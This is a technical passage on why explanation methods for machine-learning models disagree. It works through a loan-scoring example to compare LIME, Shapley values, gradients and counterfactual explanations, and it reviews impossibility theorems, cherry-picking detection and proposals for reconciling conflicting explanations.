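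### Fitting a linear function to the loan model

In the loan applicant's record, all four features are 1. We create altered records by keeping each feature with probability p, independently of the others, and resetting the rest to 0. We then fit a linear function to the scores of these records by least squares. Because the features vary independently, each coefficient is the average score of the records that keep the feature minus the average score of those that reset it.

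Keeping D always adds 3, and keeping Q always adds 2.5. Keeping H adds 4 only if U is still present, which happens with probability p, so H's coefficient is 4p. U's coefficient is also 4p.

| p | H | U | D | Q | Same values as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | adding each problem alone to a clean record |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | – |
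| near 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | gradient, occlusion |

As p grows, H and U overtake Q at p = 0.625 and D at p = 0.75. The model and the applicant stay the same, and only the weighting of the altered records changes.

The fit matches Shapley values at p = 0.5 only because the formula has no joint effect of more than two features. If three features shared a joint effect, this fit would give each of them a quarter of it, while Shapley values would give each a third. For any model, however, the Shapley values equal the average of the fit's coefficients over all p from 0 to 1. Here the average of 4p is 2.

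### LIME's kernel width

LIME has a setting that acts as p. Suppose it switches each feature off with probability one half and gives a record with m features switched off the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. Each further feature switched off multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weighted records therefore have the same distribution as if LIME had kept each feature with probability

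p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/(2ν²)))

A wide kernel brings p close to 0.5, and a narrow one brings it close to 1. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default width as 0.75 times the number of features. For the loan model, that is 3, which makes p about 0.51. H and U then get 2.06 each, and D and Q rank highest. At a width of 0.5, H and U get 3.52 each and rank highest. As the width shrinks, they overtake D at about 0.67.

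With numerical features, LIME's results can be harder to predict. LIME divides each feature's range into bins and fits the linear function to whether each sample falls in the same bin as the input. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, the coefficients are on average proportional to the gradient. But the constant differs between features and depends on the kernel width. They tested the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight irrelevant features added. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, x₂'s coefficient vanished.

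They found no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width. A very wide kernel makes LIME fit one simple function to the whole model, and a very narrow one puts nearly all the weight on the unaltered input, which leaves nothing to fit.

### No explanation fits everywhere

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the class of simple functions that an explanation may use, and let d(s, G) be the smallest worst-case loss of any function in G. If an explanation from G has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(s, G). The theorem assumes a loss that is zero exactly when model and explanation agree throughout the neighbourhood. The bound is trivial when d(s, G) is 0, which happens when the model itself belongs to G.

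On the loan model, the fit with p near 1 approaches

−4 + 4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5Q

This function gives the correct score for the applicant and for each of her four single corrections. For anyone with neither a short history nor high utilisation, however, it is 4 points too low. The fit at p = 0.5 is

−1 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q

which is wrong by exactly 1 point for each of the sixteen possible records. No linear function has a smaller worst error than that.

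The proof finds an input that the explanation describes badly and builds a neighbourhood containing it, but that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. For example, an applicant who wants to know the effect of one correction is unaffected if her explanation is wrong for people with clean records. The theorem shows that no method is best for every purpose, but there may still be one that is good for hers.

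Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best with Gaussian noise, while the other five methods tested, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, did best when features were set to zero. Each group did best on the kind of change its own neighbourhood contains, or a similar kind, so these results support the theory but don't show which group is more useful.

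### How methods divide joint effects

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement to two choices. The first is how much of a joint effect each feature receives. A pure effect measures what a feature does when all other features are absent, and a full effect measures what it does when they are all present. A partial effect is a Shapley value. Relative to a clean record, the applicant's short history has a pure effect of 0, a partial effect of 2 and a full effect of 4.

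They prove that if two explanations treat absent features alike, any difference in a feature's attribution is a weighted sum of the joint effects that include that feature. H's only joint effect is the 4 it shares with U. D and Q have none, so the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give D 3 and Q 2.5.

### How methods fill in absent features

The other choice is how to fill in absent features, which matters when features depend on each other. So far the reference has been a clean record, but many tools average over a population instead. They can fill in absent features independently of the remaining ones, or conditionally, using only values that occur together with those of the remaining features.

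Suppose the lender's data also contains E, an exact copy of D that the formula doesn't use. One in five applicants has each of the original problems, and those four problems occur independently. The applicant's Shapley values are then:

| Absent features | H | U | D | E | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| filled in independently | 1.92 | 1.92 | 2.4 | 0 | 2 |
| filled in conditionally | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

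With independent filling-in, E gets 0 because changing it never changes the score. With conditional filling-in, learning that E is 1 means that D is 1 too, so it raises the expected score as much as learning D would. The two copies therefore split the 2.4, and delinquency falls from first to last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two ways of filling in absent features agree in general only if the features are independent.

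The conditional values would be misleading in an adverse action notice, because the lender never scored E. They would suit someone who wants to know what each entry reveals about the score.

Filling in features independently has a disadvantage too, because it creates impossible records in which D is 1 and E is 0. This is harmless here because the formula ignores E, but a complex model that uses both features might score such records strangely.

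Herbinger and colleagues write that disagreement arises solely from these two choices, but this is partly a matter of definition, since they count two explanations as disagreeing only if one of these choices causes the difference. Gradient methods can differ from other methods for another reason. If a model's score is x² and x is 1, the gradient is 2, but resetting x to 0 lowers the score by only 1. This model has a single feature, so joint effects and dependencies between features can't explain the difference.

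### Regions where explanations agree

GRANITE looks for regions of the data where two explanations agree. It splits the data as a decision tree does, at each step choosing the split that most reduces the difference between the explanations. It recomputes the explanations within each region.

The loan model needs only one split, on utilisation. Among applicants with high utilisation, the formula becomes 4H + 3D + 2.5Q, and among everyone else it is 3D + 2.5Q. Neither formula has a joint effect, so pure, partial and full effects agree within each region. Everyone in the applicant's region has high utilisation, so U gets 0 and H accounts for all of the original joint effect.

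But splitting on credit history would work just as well, and then U would account for the joint effect and H would get 0. If the two problems are equally common, nothing in GRANITE favors either split. The methods agree after the split, but the choice of region now determines which feature is assigned the joint effect, much as the choice of reference input did.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features such as the time and the weather. One useful split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. With up to three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, the difference between full and pure effects on individual predictions fell to 3 or 4 per cent of its original size. The difference between conditional and independent filling-in fell to between 11 and 16 per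 cent.

GRANITE works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. When effects change smoothly, it may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

### Sampling error

Unlike the sources of disagreement above, the sampling error in LIME and KernelSHAP shrinks as the sample grows. For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg prove a bound on LIME's sampling error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves the bound.

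Two LIME explanations that use different kernel widths would still disagree if they used more samples. On the loan model, H's coefficient would converge to 2.06 with a width of 3 and to 3.52 with a width of 0.5. If repeated runs of each method give nearly the same result and the methods still disagree, sampling error isn't the reason.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a user can infer about a model's behaviour from an attribution alone. The theorems cover methods whose attributions are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's score and the reference score, and linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of those models' attributions.

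A user's question about a model can be treated as a hypothesis test, for example whether lowering a feature by a certain amount would lower the score. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is with neural networks, some feature attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on such a test.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 1 for the input and 0 for the reference, and two models both score 3 at the input and 0 at the reference. Completeness requires the attribution to be 3 for both models. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, one model's score rises steadily, while the other's rises to 5 halfway and then falls to 3. Lowering the feature slightly from 1 therefore lowers the first model's score and raises the second's. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell which model it came from.

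The theorems leave several possibilities open:

- If the user knows that the model is linear, the second model is impossible and the attribution does reveal the direction of the effect.
- The plain gradient is not complete, and it correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimal change.
- A user who can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs can observe the answer directly.

The theorems also show that such models exist within a rich class, but they don't show how often training produces them. A complete and linear method may therefore still be informative about many real models, though users can't rely on that without checking.

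*Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates this result by citing it as proof that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. The theorems concern what a user can infer from one method's attributions, and in the one-feature example every complete method gives the same answer.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. Similarly, the loan model's joint effect can be scored as a group. Giving 4 to the pair H and U, 3 to D and 2.5 to Q describes the formula without splitting the 4 between H and U.

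### When methods must agree

If a model is linear, many of the differences disappear. Suppose feature i has weight wᵢ, its value is xᵢ and its reference value is x′ᵢ. Occlusion, Shapley values with independent filling-in, and Integrated Gradients all give it

wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The three methods still agree if the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, because each method then credits a feature with the change in that feature's curve.

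The gradient can rank features differently from the other methods even in a linear model, because it gives wᵢ, the effect of one unit of change. Suppose a score adds 0.1 for every £1,000 of debt and 2 for every missed payment. For an applicant with £50,000 of debt and one missed payment, the gradient ranks the missed payment first, with 2 against 0.1. The other methods rank debt first, with 5 against 2, when the applicant is compared with someone who has no debt and no missed payments. Han and colleagues confirmed this division on linear models of real data. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

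Attribution methods can disagree even when the model is linear. Filling in missing features from their conditional distribution can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, if that feature is a copy of one it does use. LIME's binning of feature values can give unequal coefficients to two features with equal effects.

Some pairs of methods agree on more complex models because they compute the same quantity. C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation, and KernelSHAP converges to the exact Shapley values as its sample grows.

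### Different models with the same predictions

Two models can also receive different attributions from the same method, even when they make the same predictions. Suppose one lender's formula uses 3D and another's uses 3E, where E is again an exact copy of D, so both lenders give every real applicant the same score. Independent filling-in credits D in the first model and E in the second, and both attributions are correct. Conditional filling-in gives D and E equal credit in both models, because it depends only on scores for records that can occur. The explanations then match, but they don't show which feature each formula uses.

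*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this kind of case by proving that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that some equally good models rely on the features in different orders. If one model relies more on D and another more on E, a single ranking of the two cannot be faithful to both models. A faithful ranking must either change with the model, which makes it unstable, or leave D and E unranked, which makes it incomplete.

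In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different attributions. He trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and used SHAP to explain the cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

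Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8 per cent of comparisons differed in at least one of the three most important features. On census data about income, sex was among the top three for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost, one of the tree-based models. An auditor looking for discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same predictions.

However, the models agreed on the class but not on the score. One model might give a defendant a 55 per cent probability of reoffending and another 95 per cent, and both would count as predicting high risk. SHAP explains the score, so we should expect their attributions to differ somewhat. Thackshanaramana also used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which may have widened the gap between them. When he used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was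 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main study.

He considers a controlled test his strongest evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two seeds probably produced the same model twice. The correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 between XGBoost and two similar tree-based methods better indicate how closely different models of one type agree.

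Neural networks fit his account less well. Their attributions had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of other neural networks and 0.51 with those of tree-based or linear models, so it made little difference whether the other model was also a neural network. Thackshanaramana suspects that networks trained from different random starting points learn different ways of making similar predictions, but he did not test this.

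## Disagreement among counterfactual explanations

Several changes to the loan applicant's record would each have reversed her denial, and a lender could truthfully tell her about any one of them. Counterfactual explanations can therefore differ and all be true, so their truth doesn't settle which ones she should see or who decides.

### What makes a counterfactual good

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. With x for the input and f for the model's decision, the best counterfactual is

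the e with the lowest penalty(x, e), among all e with f(e) ≠ f(x)

The condition f(e) ≠ f(x) is called validity, and it means that the changed input really does get a different decision. Validity rules out very little. The loan applicant has thirteen valid counterfactuals, one for each record that the lender would approve. The penalty has to choose among them, and it can draw on several measures:

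- Proximity is how small the total change is, usually measured as a distance between the two inputs.
- Sparsity is how few features change.
- Plausibility is how realistic the changed input is, for example whether the data contain many similar records.
- Actionability is whether the person could make the change. Some versions also take into account that changing one feature affects others.

Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines for choosing among these measures, apart from checking validity, and many of the measures conflict. Suppose a 25-year-old who earns €25,000 would get a different decision either at age 70 on the same income or at age 35 on €65,000. The first change is sparser because only age differs, but the second is closer once both features are put on the same scale. For the loan applicant, clearing H and clearing U tie on sparsity and proximity, but clearing U is more actionable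 because she can do it sooner.

Counterfactuals also differ in how widely they apply. Suppose a second lender approves only people who have a guarantor and no delinquency, and it turns down a man who has a guarantor but also a delinquency. Clearing the delinquency would get him the loan, but would not help someone without a guarantor. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that no method can meet three conditions at once: it always gives an explanation, the explanation mentions only values that differ from the person's own, and everyone with those values gets a different decision. The man's case shows why, because "no delinquency" is the only new value that helps him and it does not help everyone. They distinguish five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing methods produce the type that needs to work only for the person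 concerned.

### Minimal changes and guaranteeing sets

A minimal change is a set of features that can reverse the decision if they change, where every feature in the set is needed. The applicant has three: H alone, U alone, or D and Q together. A guaranteeing set is a set of features whose present values fix the decision whatever values the other features take, where again every feature is needed. She has two: H, U and D, or H, U and Q.

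In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove that the list of guaranteeing sets and the list of minimal changes determine each other. Every guaranteeing set contains at least one feature from each minimal change, and removing any feature from the set would leave some change unrepresented. Such a set is called a minimal hitting set. To hit all three of the applicant's minimal changes, a set needs H, U and either D or Q, which gives exactly her two guaranteeing sets. The same procedure turns those two sets back into the three minimal changes.

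If a set of features had nothing in common with some minimal change that reverses the decision, the applicant could make that change and leave the whole set as it was. The set would therefore not guarantee the original decision.

A rationale that names H, U and D and a counterfactual that names only U therefore look different but are consistent. The counterfactual also implies that U is in every guaranteeing set, because changing U is enough by itself. But someone who learns only that clearing D and Q would work can't tell that U mattered. The lists of rationales and counterfactuals determine each other only when they are complete, and for a large model a complete list may be too long to read or require too much computation.

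### The criticism of Shapley values from logic

H and U are in both of the applicant's guaranteeing sets, but the Shapley values of her score rank them last.

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang see conflicts between Shapley values and guaranteeing sets as a reason to distrust Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one guaranteeing set, and irrelevant otherwise. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they use a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, in which only features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee the prediction, so feature 1 is irrelevant. They argue that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*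 (2023), a relevant feature can even have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

The loan model has none of these failures, because all four of its features are relevant. Its order is reversed because the Shapley values explain the score, while the guaranteeing sets explain the decision. If the Shapley values also explain the decision, with denial as 1 and approval as 0, they are 5/12 each for H and U and 1/12 each for D and Q relative to a clean record, and the conflict disappears. This doesn't answer the critics, because the Shapley values in their examples already explain decisions.

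Shapley values can still give weight to an irrelevant feature, as they do for the man with a guarantor. His delinquency alone guarantees the denial, so the guarantor is irrelevant. In the critics' version of Shapley values, absent features take every possible value equally often. His lender denies three of the four possible kinds of applicant, so the average denial rate starts at 3/4. Learning only that he has a guarantor lowers it to 1/2, and learning only about the delinquency raises it to 1. The resulting Shapley values are −1/8 for the guarantor and 3/8 for the delinquency.

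One reply is that the two calculations measure different things. The Shapley value of −1/8 correctly reflects that having a guarantor makes denial less likely on average, while the guaranteeing set shows that the guarantor made no difference to this denial. But the critics are still right that a nonzero Shapley value doesn't always mean the decision depended on that feature, although it is commonly read that way.

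It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses two possible objections, that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that its examples are few. It leaves versions that use a reference input to future work, and notes that computing exact Shapley values for complex models is unrealistic.

### A comparison of twelve methods

The largest study of this disagreement is by Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*. They compared ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP and Anchors on 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network and explained 200 of each model's predictions with every method, for a total of about 192,000 explanations.

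Rank measures don't suit counterfactuals, which have no ranking and vary in length. Brughmans and colleagues therefore treated each explanation as a set of features and used three measures:

- Feature disagreement of a with b is the share of the features in explanation a that are missing from explanation b.
- Relative feature exclusion is the share of all features that at least one explanation leaves out.
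- Relative feature span is the share of all features that at least one explanation includes.

One example is a 26-year-old woman whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. An algorithm called CFproto changed ten of her 14 features and another called WIT changed seven, with five in common. The feature disagreement is therefore 50 per cent as a share of CFproto's changes and 29 per cent as a share of WIT's. The sparsity version of a third algorithm, NICE, changed only her capital gains. A fourth, SEDC, gave a valid but hardly plausible counterfactual, a man who had never married but whose family relationship was "wife".

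These are the averages over all 40 datasets:

| Explanations available | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network | Span, random forest | Span, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four algorithms that aim only for a small change | 97.0% | 97.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Six that also aim for plausibility | 98.6% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| All ten counterfactual algorithms | 99.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
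| All ten, SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73.9% | 72.8% |

A provider that could choose among the ten algorithms could avoid mentioning almost any single feature, and could include a feature of its choice about six times in ten. The results varied little with the type of model but much more with the dataset, ranging from about 20 to 100 per cent.

The exclusion figures partly reflect how few features counterfactuals change. The sparsest version of NICE changed only 14 to 16 per cent of the features, so it left out about 85 per cent on its own. But only 0.4 per cent of features were in all ten explanations, so a provider could avoid nearly any feature that NICE included by switching to another algorithm. The figures also count each feature separately, and hiding sex, race and marital status together is harder because a single explanation has to omit all three.

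Span also depends on length. The algorithms that aim for plausibility tend to change more features (GeCo, for example, changed about 74 per cent on average), so their larger span is not clear evidence that they disagree more.

### Counterfactuals compared with attributions

Brughmans and colleagues also found that SHAP and Anchors disagreed with the counterfactual algorithms more than those algorithms disagreed with each other. SHAP's explanation of the random forest omitted 81 per cent of the features that the sparsest version of NICE changed, and its explanation of the neural network omitted 86 per cent.

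These figures should be read with caution. The researchers say they used SHAP's seven most important features. Three of the datasets have only six features, so SHAP should have named all of them and the combined span should have been 100 per cent, but it was between 60 and 89 per cent. SHAP must therefore often have contributed fewer than seven features, which would increase the disagreement.

Ignatiev and colleagues, by contrast, report a strong correlation between minimal changes and SHAP in their experiments. The difference may arise because their algorithms can list many minimal changes for one prediction, whereas Brughmans and colleagues took one counterfactual from each algorithm. On the loan model, the single change "clear U" involves neither of the top two features by Shapley value, but the full list of minimal changes covers all four features. A single counterfactual can easily omit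 features that an attribution includes, even if both explanations are correct.

### Cherry-picking

If a provider can choose among many valid counterfactuals, it can choose one that hides something. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking using a specification with three parts: the models the provider considered, the explanation methods it considered (each random seed counts as a separate method), and a rule that ranks the resulting counterfactuals without ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the rule does not rank it first.

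The definition assumes that the provider fixed the rule before seeing the candidates. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman on €25,000 with a temporary job is refused a loan. Two of her five counterfactuals are:

| Changed record | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A man on €28,000 | 2 | 1.04 |
| A 31-year-old woman on €26,000 with a permanent job | 3 | 1.02 |

A lender whose rule is to change the fewest features should report the first row, which reveals that the decision depended on gender. To hide this, the lender can report the other counterfactual and claim that its rule was to choose the one at the shortest distance. Both rules are reasonable, so the claim looks honest. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for a provider withholding or selectively reporting parts of the real specification.

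What an auditor can detect depends on how much the provider discloses.

An auditor with full access has the models, code, seeds and stated rule, and can rerun everything. Hinns and colleagues tested this kind of audit on census records, using a random forest and ten seeds of DiCE, a counterfactual algorithm. They imagined a provider that secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, a check of ten records was enough to expose this. When it claimed to report the sparsest, a check of the first ten records found nothing wrong, because many counterfactuals tied, but among the first 100 records, eight explanations were worse than the stated rule allowed.

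An auditor with partial access lacks something, such as the seeds or the model. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 model seeds and 50 counterfactual seeds, once with all features editable and once with the sensitive ones locked, and averaged the results of each run over 500 records. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the locked version changed fewer features on average, although one might expect locking to produce longer explanations. This version of DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so locking some features can prevent it from making useless changes. Differences between seeds were often larger than the effect of cherry-picking.

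Hinns and colleagues prove that detection from explanations alone is impossible when nothing restricts the models, methods and rules the provider might have used. Detection can be possible if the provider claims to use a simple model. For example, suppose the explanations show that women need an income above €50,000 and men need one below €50,000. No linear model of income and gender can behave that way, so a provider who claims to use one must be wrong.

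These experiments use one main dataset and one family of algorithms, so they show that cherry-picking can be hard to detect, but not how often it would go undetected. The results with full access are fairly encouraging, since an auditor with a precise rule and enough records detected the cherry-picking both times. The harder problem is that an auditor can only check the specification the provider discloses. Even if the auditor can reproduce every reported explanation, the provider may have tried other seeds or methods without disclosing them.

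### Several counterfactuals or one fixed rule

Laugel and colleagues argue for showing people several diverse counterfactuals. No single counterfactual can be best on every measure, and developers rarely justify how they combine the measures. Developers also usually don't know what a user needs, so a varied set is more likely to contain something useful. For the loan applicant, all three minimal changes would fit in a short letter, and together they reveal both sets of problems that guaranteed her denial.

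Brughmans and colleagues warn that with more features, the full list of counterfactuals may be overwhelming. Someone then has to select a few, which again gives them a chance to hide things. Asking for a diverse selection does not settle which ones to include, because researchers have proposed many definitions of diversity and some of them conflict.

Hinns and colleagues recommend that each field, such as banking, agree in advance on standard methods, ranking rules and seeds, and that providers disclose how much computation they used. This would leave less room to choose an explanation after seeing the alternatives. But a fixed rule can still select an unhelpful counterfactual. For the loan applicant, H and U tie under a rule that selects the counterfactual with the fewest changes. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, she learns only that she needs a longer credit history.

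The two proposals are compatible, because a rule fixed in advance can return several counterfactuals. Stefanowski describes a method that comes close to this. It collects counterfactuals from several algorithms and discards any counterfactual if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. If only a few remain, the user can look through them; otherwise, a fixed formula picks one. This procedure seems better than a single fixed answer or a free choice of several, provided the algorithms and measures are fixed in advance.

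However, no single rule for choosing counterfactuals suits both giving advice and detecting discrimination. A rule that permits only actionable changes excludes changes to sex or race, even when one of them would reverse the decision. It therefore gives the same explanations as the dishonest provider in Hinns and colleagues' experiments. Someone who suspects discrimination needs a search that can change those features.

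## What a disagreement shows and what can be done about it

When two explanations of one prediction conflict, it is natural to conclude that at least one of them is wrong about the model. The argument has four steps:

1. Two explanations of one prediction conflict.
2. Both claim to state the same fact about the model.
3. When two claims about the same fact conflict, at most one of them is right.
4. Therefore at least one of the explanations is unfaithful.

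The conclusion follows from the premises, but explanations that conflict often measure different things. For the loan applicant's short history (H), the gradient is 4, which is the rate at which her score rises with H. The Shapley value is 2, which is the average amount H adds to her score over every possible order of adding the features. Both values are correct for the loan model, so neither explanation is unfaithful, even though they rank different features first.

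The argument does work for two runs of one method with the same settings. The two LIME runs with five records each assigned the whole joint effect to different features. Both runs estimated the coefficients that LIME would reach with unlimited samples, so they could not both be right. Both were wrong, because H and U play identical roles in the formula and would have equal coefficients with unlimited samples. Such a conflict proves that at least one of the explanations is wrong, and both may be.

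The text around the numbers can also create a real conflict. If a lender wrote one notice from the gradient and another from the Shapley values, and described both as listing "the problems whose correction would lower your score most", the Shapley notice would be false even though the values are correct. Shanklin and colleagues credit Jacovi and Goldberg with the related proposal that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain people attribute to it.

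### Agreement can be a shared error

Explanations that agree can still be wrong, because methods can share a weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features off, which can produce records that no real person has. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. They trained a model to discriminate on realistic records but not on unrealistic ones, so that explanations from either method looked harmless. Comparing the two methods would not have helped to reveal the discrimination.

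Methods can also agree on something true that users misread. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that is not associated with the outcome but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

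In a simple example with two features, X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the outcome and X₂ is independent of Y. The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly and gives both features a weight of 1. X₂ is called a suppressor because the model uses it only to cancel out the X₂ term in X₁. Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all attribute importance to suppressors. If age is a suppressor, a doctor who sees it near the top of several explanations might reject a sound model, and a researcher might look for a link between age and the disease that doesn't exist.

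Faithfulness metrics don't detect the misreading, because removing X₂ makes the predictions worse and so a high attribution looks justified. It is justified as a claim about the formula, though Haufe and colleagues are less willing to accept this. They point out that the model's output is statistically independent of X₂, and say such cases challenge the idea of a model "using" a feature.

### A protocol for deciding whether a disagreement is substantive

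*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short protocol for investigating a conflict between two attributions:

1. Check that both methods explain the same model score and use the same features. Attributions to pixels and to regions, for example, are not comparable.
2. Compare their reference inputs and the ways they fill in absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
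4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these points.

The gradient and Shapley vectors fail the comparison of reference inputs because the gradient has no reference input, so the question they are meant to answer needs to be clearer. The two LIME runs fail the check on approximation error and need more samples.

Occlusion and Shapley values, however, pass every check. They explain the same score with the same four features and the same clean record, and their numbers are exact. Their disagreement would therefore count as substantive under the protocol, yet neither method is wrong. The survey also states a broader principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods also share a path and a distribution of altered inputs. This principle would catch the case because occlusion and Shapley values use different altered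 records, so the protocol needs a further check for such differences.

The survey goes too far, though, when it says that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. When computed exactly with the same reference input, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with independent filling-in agree on any model whose effects simply add up. If they disagree, the model must contain a joint effect. On the loan model, the disagreement over H and U points to the pair that interacts. A developer can learn this without deciding that either method is wrong. Agreement is less reliable evidence that a model has no joint effects, because several can cancel out.

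The protocol only works if people report what they did. The survey therefore proposes a list of ten things to report with any attribution, including the output explained, the reference input, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples, the random seeds and the failures likely in that setting. The list is not an agreed standard. The survey's one-paragraph example, for a credit-risk model, includes a warning that the features income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

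### Choosing one explanation

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between explanations is to choose the one that answers the user's question. For example, occlusion suits an applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most. But someone must first decide what the question is, and a legal phrase such as "principal reasons" can correspond to more than one question.

Choosing the explanation with the best faithfulness score moves that decision into the choice of metric. Infidelity, for example, gives the best score to the method whose resets are most like the evaluator's. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric partly determines which explanation is rated more faithful, so it is not neutral.

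Scores are more useful once we know which question the explanation should answer. If a lender has good reasons to report Shapley values, for example, it can score two estimation methods by how close they come to the exact values, and that comparison has a right answer.

### Averaging

Another option is to combine the explanations. The average of the gradient vector (4, 4, 3, 2.5) and the Shapley vector (2, 2, 3, 2.5) is (3, 3, 3, 2.5). This average equals the linear fit to altered records that keep each of the applicant's problems with probability 0.75, but it answers neither of the original questions. Correcting H would lower her score by 4, not 3, and the average's total of 11.5 is not the gap between her score and that of a clean record.

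As a prediction of score changes, the average is a compromise. These are the infidelities of the three vectors, where lower is better:

| Features reset together | Gradient | Shapley | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The average is never the worst of the three vectors, and for pairs it is the best, because the two original vectors err on different pairs. It might suit someone who wants rough predictions for many kinds of change, but the applicant would learn only that three of her problems tie for first place.

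Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, object to averaging attributions in a related problem, where one method explains several models that fit the data about equally well. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which features x₁ and x₂ had interchangeable roles. For an input where the two features had equal values, the average SHAP attribution was 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, which suggests a difference that is not in the data. Four networks ranked x₂ higher, while the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x₁ higher. The average does not show this disagreement.

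### Reporting only what the explanations share

Laberge and colleagues would instead report only the orderings on which every well-performing model agrees. This gives a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered. All five networks rank x₁ and x₂ above the other two features, so the partial order does too, but it does not order x₁ and x₂ themselves. Laberge and colleagues also prove that every ordering in the partial order appears in the rankings produced by averaging, so a partial order can omit orderings but never contradicts the average.

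The same rule can be applied across different methods. For the loan applicant, the gradient ranks H and U above D and Q, while Shapley values rank D and Q above H and U. The only ordering that holds under both methods is "D above Q", which is nearly useless to her because correcting either D or Q alone would not get her the loan. Including more methods could only remove orderings.

Laberge and colleagues suggest that users may treat unordered features as equally important and choose between them with background knowledge. That makes sense when the disagreement comes from similar models trained on the same data. It would be a mistake for the loan vectors, because H clearly ranks above D for one question and below it for the other.

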